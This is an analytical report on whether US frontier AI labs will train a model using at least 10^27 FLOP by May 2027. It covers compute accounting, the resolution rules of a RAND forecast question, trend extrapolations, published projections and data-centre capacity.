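# Whether US frontier labs will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP by May 2027: the case for and against

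## What the question asks and how training compute is counted

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of such operations per second.) According to *Data on AI Models*, a public database from the research organisation Epoch AI, the first model above 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models of that size.

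In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a programme of the American research institute RAND that gathered probability forecasts from several thousand people, asked whether anyone would train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP and publish it before 1 June 2027. It took separate forecasts for US and non-US developers. The US answer depends on a few "frontier labs", the companies that train the most capable models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. When the question opened, the largest known model was xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the threshold.

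Whether a model was trained with at least 10^27 FLOP is mostly a matter of fact. But labs rarely publish the number, and two careful people's counts for the same training run can differ by a factor of two.

### Where the operations come from

A language model consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text and other data. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. After each batch, the training software measures the error in the predictions and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the software rewards success, making the behavior that led to it more likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes RL in *Measuring model capabilities for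 pacing the frontier* (2026) as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

For pretraining the arithmetic is easy to tally. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice that, another 4. Hence the standard formula, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out for its database:

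training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The word "active" matters because many of the largest models are "mixtures of experts", which divide their parameters into groups and use only a few of them to process any given token. The idle groups require no arithmetic. If a model trains on the same data twice, the tokens count twice.

For 10^27 FLOP, the formula fixes only the product of parameters and tokens, so calculating actual sizes also requires the ratio between them. An old rule of thumb for models without experts is 20 tokens per parameter. Then 6 × 20 × (parameters)² = 10^27, which gives about 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens. Mixtures of experts do best with more tokens per active parameter. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on the forum LessWrong, had been using 120 for a model that activates an eighth of its parameters at a time. At that ratio,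 10^27 FLOP means about 1.2 trillion active parameters (over 9 trillion in all) and 140 trillion tokens. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov lowered his guess to 60 after Anthropic released new information about its compute. That ratio gives about 1.7 trillion active parameters and 100 trillion tokens.

If the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed, ten times the compute trains a model only 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text.

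The other way to reach a total goes through the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the speed the manufacturer advertises. Epoch AI uses 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s for Nvidia's H800, the version of the H100 chip made for the Chinese market, and the H100 has the same peak. Utilisation is the share of that speed a real run achieves. It is below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for one another. Epoch's usual range for large runs is 30 to 50 per cent. At 40 per cent, 100,000 H100s would need a little under ten months to reach 10^27 FLOP. They would need about thirteen months at 30 per cent and under eight at 50 per cent.

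The two methods agree well when a developer is open about its work. Epoch AI's *Records* works through Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. The first formula gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta also reported 1.72 million hours of chip time, which at an assumed 40 per cent utilisation gives 7.7 × 10^23, about 8 per cent lower. But the big labs now generally keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) noted. Epoch then has to guess at the inputs or work backwards from test scores. To do the latter, it fits a curve of scores against compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that matches the scores of the model in question.

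Number formats complicate the hardware method because chips do arithmetic faster when each number takes up fewer bits. On most recent chips, FP8, which uses 8 bits per number, runs about twice as fast as BF16, which uses 16. Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin generation. The same chips running for the same number of months can therefore produce very different FLOP totals depending on the format, which outsiders usually cannot see.

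### The rules

The Initiative opened the question on 17 September 2025 and set it to close on 1 June 2027. These are the conditions in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025):

- The model must have used at least 10^27 FLOP in training. Its field makes no difference: a biology model would do as well as a chatbot.
- Its publication date must be 31 May 2027 or earlier.
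- The evidence is either a direct statement by the developer or an estimate by Epoch AI. A developer's statement takes precedence over any outside estimate.
- Epoch labels its estimates "Confident", "Likely", "Speculative" or "Unknown". The label has no bearing on the outcome.
- If there is no developer statement and Epoch no longer provides estimates, the Initiative's staff consult experts, other research organisations' estimates, or both.
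- If a model comes out without compute information, the staff wait for Epoch's estimate. Should the model qualify, the question resolves as of the model's publication date, and forecasts made after that date go unscored.
- If information or estimates emerge after the opening showing that a model published before the opening had already used 10^27 FLOP, the question is void.

The Initiative told forecasters to find American models by filtering Epoch's table for entries whose country "is exactly" the United States, and to find the others by filtering for entries with no US link. An entry that listed both the US and another country would appear in neither list. Epoch allows such entries, and it also has a "Multinational" tag. Google DeepMind, a London-based lab with an American parent, is the most obvious developer this could affect. It would be unreasonable to deny that a Google model came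 from a US entity, and the filters are only instructions for viewing the table, but the wording doesn't settle the point.

### What follows from them

A model trained with enough compute does not count if it is still unpublished on 31 May 2027. Publication does not require a public release, though. Epoch defines a model's publication date as its "publication, announcement, or release date", and its database has a category for unreleased models, which the public cannot use. A lab that announced a model in May 2027 but withheld it over security worries would probably meet the condition. Epoch's conventions for incomplete dates could also matter in a close case. If it knows only the month, it enters the 15th, and if it knows only the year, it enters 1 July, which in 2027 would be a month too late.

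The deadline applies to the model, but evidence of its training compute can come later. Suppose a model released in spring 2026 took 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP to train and nobody outside the company knows. If the developer discloses the figure in 2027, or Epoch estimates it, the question resolves "Yes" as of spring 2026. A forecast made in December 2026 therefore depends partly on whether a lab has already trained such a model.

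The same kind of discovery about a model from before 17 September 2025 would void the question instead. This is a real possibility, because Grok 4's estimate was half the threshold and even Epoch's narrowest confidence band allows for an error of a factor of three. A large enough upward revision of that one entry would void the question.

The question resolves on Epoch AI's central estimate, so the confidence bands have no effect on the outcome. Epoch intends the bands as 90 per cent intervals: a "Confident" figure should be right to within a factor of 3, a "Likely" one within 10 and a "Speculative" one within about 31. A speculative entry of exactly 10^27 FLOP would therefore produce a "Yes", even though its interval runs from about 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^28, while a confident entry of 9.5 × 10^26 would not. Epoch marks speculative entries with a question mark on its graphs to warn readers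 against treating them as precise, and says that some rest on benchmark scores or leaks.

The biggest gap in the question's rules is how they handle a training run whose compute nobody discloses. Epoch normally adds major models to its database within two weeks of release, but only 1,429 of the 3,731 models there (38 per cent) have a compute figure. Coverage of famous models is surely better, since the database includes thousands of obscure ones, but Epoch doesn't have to estimate compute for any particular model. The experts are consulted only if Epoch has stopped providing estimates, and it has not. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* shows that the database was updated on 24 November 2026. Read literally, the rules set no date by which the staff must stop waiting for a figure from the developer or Epoch, so a lab could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP and sell it to millions of people without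 the question ever resolving "Yes".

The question may also never be scored, because the RAND Forecasting Initiative has shut down. By August 2026 its site was a read-only archive, with 298 of its 409 published questions scored. Under its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the initiative's team had "sole discretion" over the correct answer, and the archive's front page lists no successor. In December 2025, the crowd in its *Forecasted Questions* gave US developers an 81 per cent chance. Metaculus had already annulled a similar question, *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), which concerned an official finding of 10^26 FLOP before 2026. Forecasters put the probability at 90 per cent when the site's administrators annulled it in January 2025.

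The rules still provide a fairly precise definition, but whoever applies them in June 2027 will have no arbiter to settle disagreements.

### What Epoch includes in the total

If no developer discloses its training compute, the answer depends on how Epoch AI counts it. Epoch's conventions were in place before the question opened. Its *Changelog*, as of May 2026, listed no change to the documentation after July 2025.

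Reinforcement learning (RL) compute almost certainly counts. Epoch's field definitions describe training compute as the total for a model, "pretrain + finetune", where fine-tuning means further training of an already pretrained model. That description covers RL, which is also named in the definition of the neighbouring field for training time. The estimation page gives fine-tuning compute its own column, which is most naturally read as a breakdown of the total, though one could read it as a separate quantity. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also supports counting RL, because it compares the two OpenAI models on overall training compute and attributes GPT-5's lower figure to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training, the work done after pretraining, on a smaller model.

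It is less clear which RL operations should be counted. The model first generates attempts, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and then trains on them, which takes about 6. If a lab generates many attempts and discards most of them, generation may account for most of the compute. The factor of 6 does not account for this, and neither of Epoch's two documentation pages gives a separate rule for it. Estimating compute from the hardware instead still requires choosing a utilisation figure. In its work on research spending, Epoch assumes 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and only 5 to 20 per cent for RL. At the midpoints, a month of RL adds half as many FLOP as a month of pretraining on the same chips. For a model whose pretraining took 8 × 10^26 FLOP, the choice of utilisation figure could determine whether the total reaches 10^27.

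Epoch's total also includes the compute of any earlier pretrained model that the developer used as a component. If a lab pretrains a base model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and trains it with another 5 × 10^26 in 2027, the later model has a total of 1.1 × 10^27 and qualifies. Nesov reads the published loss curves (records of how well successive models predict text) as a sign that OpenAI and Anthropic both keep pretraining the same base and release versions of it along the way. If so, a family of models could pass 10^27 FLOP without any single run of record size. It is unclear how Epoch would treat the compute of a "teacher" model, one whose outputs served as training data for another, because a teacher is not a component in the ordinary sense and the documentation has no rule for it.

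Epoch doesn't adjust its operation counts for precision, so an 8-bit (FP8) multiplication counts the same as a 16-bit (BF16) one. (When a chip fuses a multiplication and an addition into one step, Epoch counts two operations.) A lab that switches from BF16 to FP8 can therefore double its counted compute, or more than double it, on the same chips. Epoch estimates that, over time, lower precision has increased the training compute delivered per unit of power eightfold. Some labs may not have switched to FP8, however. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* describes a slow spread, and in its spending work Epoch assumes BF16 unless the developer states otherwise. If it applied that default to an FP8 run whose precision the developer hadn't disclosed, its hardware-based estimate would be half the true count or less.

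None of these conventions binds a developer, and under the rules the developer's statement takes precedence. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its Claude models of that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN reported that a follow-up post confirmed the figure included RL, but Nesov, in the same thread, still called these "FLOPs of undeterminate nature" because the company had not given the number format. This ambiguity matters little at 10^26 but could change how the question resolves near 10^27. A lab that left out RL, or converted its FP8 operations into half as many BF16 ones, could truthfully publish a figure below the threshold for a model that Epoch would have placed above it.

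## What past trends and forecasters predicted

The training compute of well-known AI models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, by Epoch AI's count. If growth had continued at its usual pace, some lab would have passed 10^27 FLOP between the summer of 2025 and early 2026, well over a year before the deadline. But Grok 4, the largest publicly known model by training compute, fell short of 10^27.

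### The trend

Training compute has grown a little faster for the largest language models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, estimates that it has grown 5 times a year since 2020, or doubled every 5.2 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6 times a year. The trend covers models that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Epoch estimates each model's compute, plots the logarithm against the publication date and fits a straight line, whose slope is the growth rate. It calculates the interval by refitting the line to many random resamples of the same models.

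The growth rate of training compute doesn't depend much on which models go into the sample. In an earlier analysis with data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 5.0 times a year among the ten largest language models after mid-2020, with an interval from 3.1 to 7.3. Compute for the biggest models from OpenAI and from Google DeepMind also grew about 5 times a year, and for Meta's about 7. Compute for frontier models of every kind grew 4.2 times a year after 2018.

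Epoch also checked whether the trend would have predicted the models that followed. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Growth of 4 times a year would have led to 10^25 by March 2023, and growth of 5 times a year to 3 × 10^25. GPT-4, released that month, took an estimated 2 × 10^25. This was an easy test, because Epoch had derived both rates from data that included GPT-4. With only the data available before GPT-3, it would have had to choose between 3.2 times a year (all notable models) and 6.9 (frontier models). Those rates give a range of roughly 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25, which includes the GPT-4 estimate but is wide.

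Growth in training compute has also slowed before. In 2018 OpenAI calculated that the compute used by record-setting models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than 11-fold growth a year. The RAND Forecasting Initiative included this figure in the background to its question. If that rate had continued from GPT-3, a model would have used nearly 3 × 10^26 FLOP by March 2023, more than ten times what GPT-4 used. Epoch dates the slowdown to around 2018 and tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters at around 10^22 FLOP.

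The slope is also sensitive to a few unusual systems. Epoch excluded two of DeepMind's game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Including them lowers the recent growth rate of frontier training compute from 4.2x to 3.3x per year. The exclusion was easier to justify before language models also began generating their own training data in reinforcement learning.

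### When the trend reaches 10^27

A training run of 10^27 FLOP would use 50 times as much compute as GPT-4, which used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Growth by that factor takes 2.4 years if training compute increases fivefold per year and 2.8 years if it increases fourfold. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is half of 10^27.

| Starting point | 4 times a year | 5 times a year | 6 times a year |
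|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | January 2026 | August 2025 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | January 2026 | December 2025 | November 2025 |

All of these dates have passed. The two rows agree at fourfold annual growth because the record grew at that rate between the two models, rising 25-fold in two years and four months. So the known record was already growing at the bottom of Epoch's interval before it stopped rising.

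Under less favourable assumptions, training compute would reach 10^27 FLOP later, but still before May 2027. At 3.2 times a year, the slower of the two growth rates a forecaster could have chosen in 2020, it would grow from GPT-4's level to 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. If Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is three times too high, growth of 4 times a year from the lower figure would reach 10^27 FLOP in October 2026.

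If the training compute of the largest model keeps growing by a factor of 4 a year from Grok 4's level in July 2025, it should reach about 7 × 10^27 FLOP by 31 May 2027. If it grows by a factor of 5 a year, it should reach about 10^28. It would stay below 10^27 only if growth averaged less than a factor of 1.44 a year over that period, which would take more than an ordinary slowdown.

### The record since Grok 4

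A 22 September 2026 copy of Epoch AI's summary page still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Based on the trend, a model trained with 3 × 10^27 FLOP or more should have existed by then.

The page may be out of date. The same copy listed about 3,200 models, around 500 fewer than Epoch's database held in November. It also gave the largest known data centre's capacity as 700,000 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of that many Nvidia H100 chips), compared with 1.5 million on the November dashboard.

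The dashboard doesn't show that the trend continued through 2026 either, because a slope fitted to almost seven years of data changes little when the last year adds few points. The dashboard also gives total growth since 2020 as about 10,000-fold. At 5 times a year, that much growth takes 5.7 years, so a line that starts in January 2020 would end around September 2025. The figures are rounded and the line may start later in 2020, but the figures are consistent with a series whose last big entry is Grok 4.

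The record for training compute could stay flat either because the labs stopped increasing the size of their largest runs or because they continued and nobody outside the labs has the numbers.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) noted that frontier developers had been publishing fewer training details. Even for 2023, it had compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable base models. The big labs disclose the least, so the missing figures are likely to include those most relevant to this forecast.

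But some labs did hold back from very large training runs, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 and Anthropic with most of its 2026 models, though Anthropic may also have trained a much larger one. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch, told the AI news publication Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that the companies were instead "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training methods. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, had explained on a podcast that a lab wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and costly pretraining run. On this account, the big run comes once the experiments have paid off. Labs kept buying chips in the meantime, so their capacity for a very large run grew even while they chose not to make one.

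Both explanations are probably right, for different periods. OpenAI's choices in 2025 are strong evidence that the extrapolated date of late 2025 was too early for at least one leading lab. There is too little evidence from 2026 to conclude much either way, and the absence of a known 10^27 FLOP model is only weak evidence that none exists.

### What drove the growth, and the limit on run length

Training compute grows when a lab uses more chips, faster chips or a longer run. The number of chips has probably contributed the most since 2018. For the five largest models at any time, Epoch AI attributes 48 per cent of the growth to additional chips. A separate Epoch estimate attributes about a third to longer runs, which leaves perhaps a fifth for faster chips. Epoch left out chip utilisation because it grew by a factor of only about 1.1 a year and figures were available for only 22 models.

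The contribution from longer runs can't last. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown 1.4 times a year since 2020, and argued that runs of more than about nine months don't pay. The reason is the cost of starting early. Suppose a lab wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of D years has to start D years before that date, with the chips and methods of the time. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of e^g a year, the result is proportional to:

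D × e^(−gD)

A training run that must end by a fixed date achieves the most when its length, D, is 1/g, where g is the combined rate at which methods and chips improve. A longer run does more arithmetic but loses more by starting with worse methods and chips. Epoch's median estimates are that methods improve by a factor of 3 a year and chips, per dollar, by a factor of 1.35. The combined factor is 4.05 a year, so g = ln 4.05 = 1.40 and D = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90 per cent interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the pace of improvement in methods is uncertain (Epoch's range is a factor of 2 to 6 a year). On current trends, frontier runs will reach this limit in May 2027, by coincidence the month of the deadline, though the interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

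After that, compute can grow only as fast as the computing power behind each run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts this growth at about 2.4 times a year, close to the 2.3 times a year for the world's total stock of Nvidia computing power. A lab can outpace the total stock only temporarily, by taking a larger share of it. Epoch's growth rates do not fit together exactly, because 2.4 times a year in computing power and 1.4 in run length multiply to about 3.4, well short of 5. Some of the gap may come from the two analyses using different samples, of 42 and 38 models.

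The limit on run length is a minor obstacle to reaching 10^27 FLOP. Even if run lengths had stopped growing the day Grok 4 came out, growth of 2.4 times a year would have doubled that model's training compute by the end of April 2026. At 40 per cent utilisation, reaching the threshold takes about 110,000 H100s in an 8.6-month run, or about 290,000 in a 100-day run, the length Epoch takes as typical of GPT-4 and Grok 3. The limit would matter more for a forecast about 10^28 FLOP.

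The argument also depends on the assumption that a lab must keep the chips and methods it started with. Epoch itself notes that developers can add new chips during a run. A lab that keeps training an existing base model can also change its methods as it goes.

### Published projections

In the spring of 2025, three groups published forecasts that did more than extrapolate past trends. All three expected a 10^27 FLOP model before the May 2027 deadline, though their predicted dates differ by more than a year.

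*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, gave the earliest date. It projected that a fictional leading company would finish training a model with 10^27 FLOP in May 2025, one with 4 × 10^27 FLOP in February 2026, and one with 2 × 10^28 FLOP in March 2027.

Dean multiplies the world's stock of AI chips by the leading company's share and by the fraction of that share used for training. For the second model, the stock is 18 million H100-equivalents, with 9 per cent at the leading company and 40 per cent of those used for training, or about 650,000 H100-equivalents. Running for eight months at 30 per cent utilisation, they do 4 × 10^27 operations, which is Dean's figure. The calculation therefore puts the company's entire training budget for the period into one model. It also allots only 5 or 6 per cent of the company's compute to research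 experiments in 2025 and 2026, which is hard to reconcile with You's description of what labs were doing. Dean called this part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast".

This prediction has been the least accurate of the three. The largest known model in July 2025 had half the compute that Dean expected two months earlier, and no known model has come near 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If a lab did train one of that size by early 2026, it has not disclosed it.

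In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI forecast how many released models would exceed various training compute thresholds. They also began with total compute, which they assumed would grow by a median factor of 4.1 a year. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent after that. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. The largest model of each year received between about 5 and 50 per cent of the training total. When that share is smaller, more developers have enough compute to train a model of similar size. They ran the simulation 1,000 times.

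The median forecast was that no models trained with more than 10^27 FLOP would be released by the end of 2025, 2 by the end of 2026, 10 by the end of 2027 and 27 by the end of 2028. The 90 per cent interval was 0 to 5 for 2026 and 1 to 20 for 2027, so about 95 per cent of the simulations had at least one such model released by the end of 2027. Because the deadline is five months into that year, the forecast implies a somewhat lower, but still high, probability.

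When Kumar and Manning ran their method on 2020 to 2023, every observed count fell within its intervals. They had fitted the method to data from those same years, so this shows only that it can reproduce the data it was fitted to. They predicted a count of zero for 2025, which matches the known record. If the 2026 count is also zero, it will be below their median but within their interval.

Epoch's May 2025 projection estimates each year's largest training run by multiplying hardware spending, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the year's other models are distributed below the largest one as they were from 2010 to 2024. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6 times a year, and the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP reaches about 10 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Models above 10^27 follow "one year later", with more than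 100 by 2030. The first known model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, so the projection implies a first model above 10^27 around February 2026.

Epoch also described a conservative scenario, in which AI disappoints, companies finish the clusters they are already building, and investment then levels off with only one or two developers still spending at that level. Models above 10^28 FLOP still appear in 2029 in this scenario. Epoch gives no date for 10^27, but it would have to come much sooner. The industry would need to do worse than what Epoch considered a plausible extreme to still be below 10^27 in mid-2027.

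Epoch's forecast and Kumar and Manning's are hard to judge because both predict how many models would exist, while the record counts only those with a compute estimate. Epoch expected that the largest models at any time would be publicly known, and that has held up reasonably well because labs announce their flagships. But labs leave out the training compute, so the forecasts could be right and still look wrong when compared with the record.

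The three projections are also less independent than they seem. Kumar and Manning based their growth rate on Dean's forecast of 3.4 times a year and the 6.3 times a year they measured in Epoch's data, giving Dean's figure three times the weight. They also took their 40 per cent figure for training from Dean, who relied on Epoch for the trend in chip efficiency. If Epoch's database lacks something important about how labs now use their compute, all three projections are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

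None of them separates American developers from others. That matters little for the first model to reach 10^27 FLOP, since GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Grok 3 and Grok 4 all came from American companies.

### What the crowds thought

Forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's platform became more confident over the winter of 2025–26. The crowd forecast for a US developer, which combines everyone's current estimates, rose from about 76 per cent on 1 December 2025 to 81 per cent on 17 December, 85 per cent around 18 January and 86 per cent on 27 January. The forecast for a non-US developer rose only from 54 per cent at the start of December to 56 per cent in January.

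Individual forecasts for the US in those two months included 80, 90, 92 and 95 per cent. Forecasts for other countries ranged more widely, from 40 to 70 per cent. Forecasters gave little reasoning for these numbers. In December, one forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, who had made almost 1,500 forecasts, confirmed 90 per cent for the US and 65 per cent for the rest of the world without giving a reason.

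The January figure predates almost everything now known about the models of 2026, including Anthropic's disclosure, and the crowd can't update it because the platform has closed. It is still useful as a record of what informed people thought of the trend just as the dates it predicted were passing.

Forecasters gave a 56 per cent chance to a developer outside the US, so they must have expected 10^27 FLOP to be an unremarkable size by mid-2027, within reach of developers behind the frontier. Much of the 14 per cent chance they gave against US labs was therefore probably doubt about whether anyone would publish or estimate the training compute, rather than about whether the labs would reach that scale, although without stated reasons this is a guess.

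Comparable forecasts elsewhere are scarce and have held up poorly. Besides the annulled question about 10^26 FLOP, Metaculus asked how much the training compute of the largest models from authoritarian and non-authoritarian countries would differ on 1 January 2030. The median of 24 forecasters was a gap of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the top of their range was 2.7 × 10^26. Training Grok 4 took almost twice that upper figure, four and a half years before the 2030 date. Unless an authoritarian country comes close to matching the leaders, these forecasts will prove much too low.

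## Whether enough data-centre capacity exists in time

American labs already have enough chips for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. Several single sites could finish one in under six weeks, and one site was large enough as early as the summer of 2025. It is harder to tell how much of a site a lab can set aside for one model while customers, researchers and sometimes rival companies use the rest.

### The chip-time for one run

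An H100 running in BF16 at 40 per cent utilisation does about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day, so a 10^27 FLOP training run needs about 29 million H100-days. That takes about 290 days with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 98 days with 300,000, and 27 days with 1.1 million. Training in FP8 would halve these times, and utilisation of 20 per cent would double them.

The FP8 times are probably closer to practice. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre estimates states that, to the best of Epoch's knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. Epoch's spending work, however, assumes BF16 by default. The rest of this section uses the BF16 times because they are more cautious.

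Epoch defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed. The conversion also holds for BF16 on most chips, but not on Nvidia's Rubin chips. If Rubin's 8-bit speed is 4.4 times its BF16 speed, the ratio Nesov gives, a Rubin site rated at a million H100-equivalents would have the BF16 speed of about 450,000 H100s. This hardly matters before June 2027, because the big sites now running use older chips.

### The sites that already run

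The largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (Epoch AI's name for xAI now that it belongs to SpaceX). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put the site at 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August 2026 and projected 1.8 million for early 2027. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* put it at 1.475 million by the end of November, so about half of the projected growth had already happened.

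The first five capacities below are from that November list. The last two are from Epoch AI's mid-2026 series of site capacities, so those sites may have grown since.

| Site | Users | H100-equivalents | Days for 10^27 FLOP, BF16 | Days, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 20 | 10 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 29 | 14 |
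| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 818,000 | 36 | 18 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 38 | 19 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 38 | 19 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft | 450,000 | 65 | 33 |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | 310,000 | 94 | 47 |

These times assume that the whole site is used to train one model. A 100-day run in BF16 would need a fifth of Colossus 2, 29 per cent of Abilene or nearly all of Pryor (the figures in the BF16 column, read as percentages).

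Unlike the other labs, Google has spread its chips over many mid-sized sites. Its second-largest site in the mid-2026 series, after Pryor, was Goodnight in Texas, with 250,000 H100-equivalents due by August. But the fifteen Google sites that Epoch expected to be running by then total about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 holds today.

All of these figures omit some capacity. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the missing capacity is probably at smaller sites, because Epoch looks for the largest first.

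An American lab has had a big enough site for more than a year. New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, reached 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. A training run that used the whole site from then on would have passed 10^27 FLOP by the end of September 2025, within two weeks of the RAND Forecasting Initiative opening its question. No such run is known, and as far as outsiders can tell, the lab has used the site for other things. The existence of capacity is therefore rather weak evidence that a run will happen, though it removes one of the main reasons why it might not.

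### How outsiders measure a data centre

Companies disclose chip counts for only a few sites, so Epoch estimates the counts for most other sites from their cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity chips use becomes heat, and the units that remove it are outdoors or on the roof, where satellites can photograph them.

To make the estimate, Epoch's staff first identify the type of cooling unit in the images, count the units, and measure the fans and floor space. They convert these measurements into cooling capacity with a statistical model they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to get IT power, the electricity available to the computers. Finally, they divide IT power by the power used by one chip and its share of the server and network to get the number of chips, and multiply that by the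 chip's peak speed. If nobody has disclosed the chip type, they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

At a Google site in Omaha, for example, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, the model estimates 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit document for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost exactly the same amount of cooling.

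Permits are the other main source. Operators need air-quality permits for their backup diesel generators, and the applications often list the number and size of the generators and sometimes include blueprints. Images taken months apart show when crews cleared the land, closed the roofs and installed the cooling. For one building at Abilene, Epoch had six separate figures for power, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

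Colossus 2 is one of the better-measured sites because SpaceX has been unusually open. The company's share-sale prospectus described a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 megawatts of power for computing. Epoch adds 14 per cent for other equipment, for a total of 239 megawatts, and counts the chips as equivalent to 278,000 H100s.

The method can fail badly when someone misreads the equipment. Epoch's first estimate for Fairwater Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, far too high for a building of that size, because staff had mistaken one type of cooler for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans. Typical errors are much smaller. Epoch expects its figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. For record-holding sites, it expects computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 and the opening date to be within three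 months, each 80 per cent of the time. The estimates can also change quickly. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, and by the end of the month Epoch had raised that figure by almost a third.

Errors of this size don't change the conclusion. If Colossus 2 had half the capacity Epoch estimates, the run would take 40 days. It would take more than six months only if the capacity were a ninth of Epoch's estimate.

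### Why new sites come late

There is plenty of evidence for doubting that the labs will have the capacity they have announced. According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), the sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) follows one of them building by building. Crews began clearing land at the end of May 2024. The first building was working 16 months later, the second by Christmas 2025, and two more in May 2026. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, but gave no date for the last two. Epoch assumes they will be running from 1 November, because the eighth building looked about as finished in March as the third had seven months before it opened. Without those two buildings,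 Abilene has 764,000 H100-equivalents and would need 38 days for a 10^27 FLOP run instead of 29.

Colossus 2 shows how fast a company can build a data centre if it avoids the usual steps. xAI bought an existing warehouse in March 2025 and had installed about 200 megawatts of cooling by late August. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, noted that Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Crusoe took 15 months to reach the same stage at Abilene. Even so, Epoch dates the first working chips to mid-October, nearly eight months after land clearing began.

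Power was difficult to arrange because Memphis residents and officials had pushed back against xAI's plans, and the local chamber of commerce had said the company would put no turbines for the new site in the city. xAI bought a disused power plant just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for up to a year without a permit. It rented many of the turbines, and their main supplier, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, expected to have more than 1.1 gigawatts running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. Local opposition led xAI to generate power a few miles away but doesn't seem to have delayed the chips much, though not every developer will be able to use a site in a neighbouring state.

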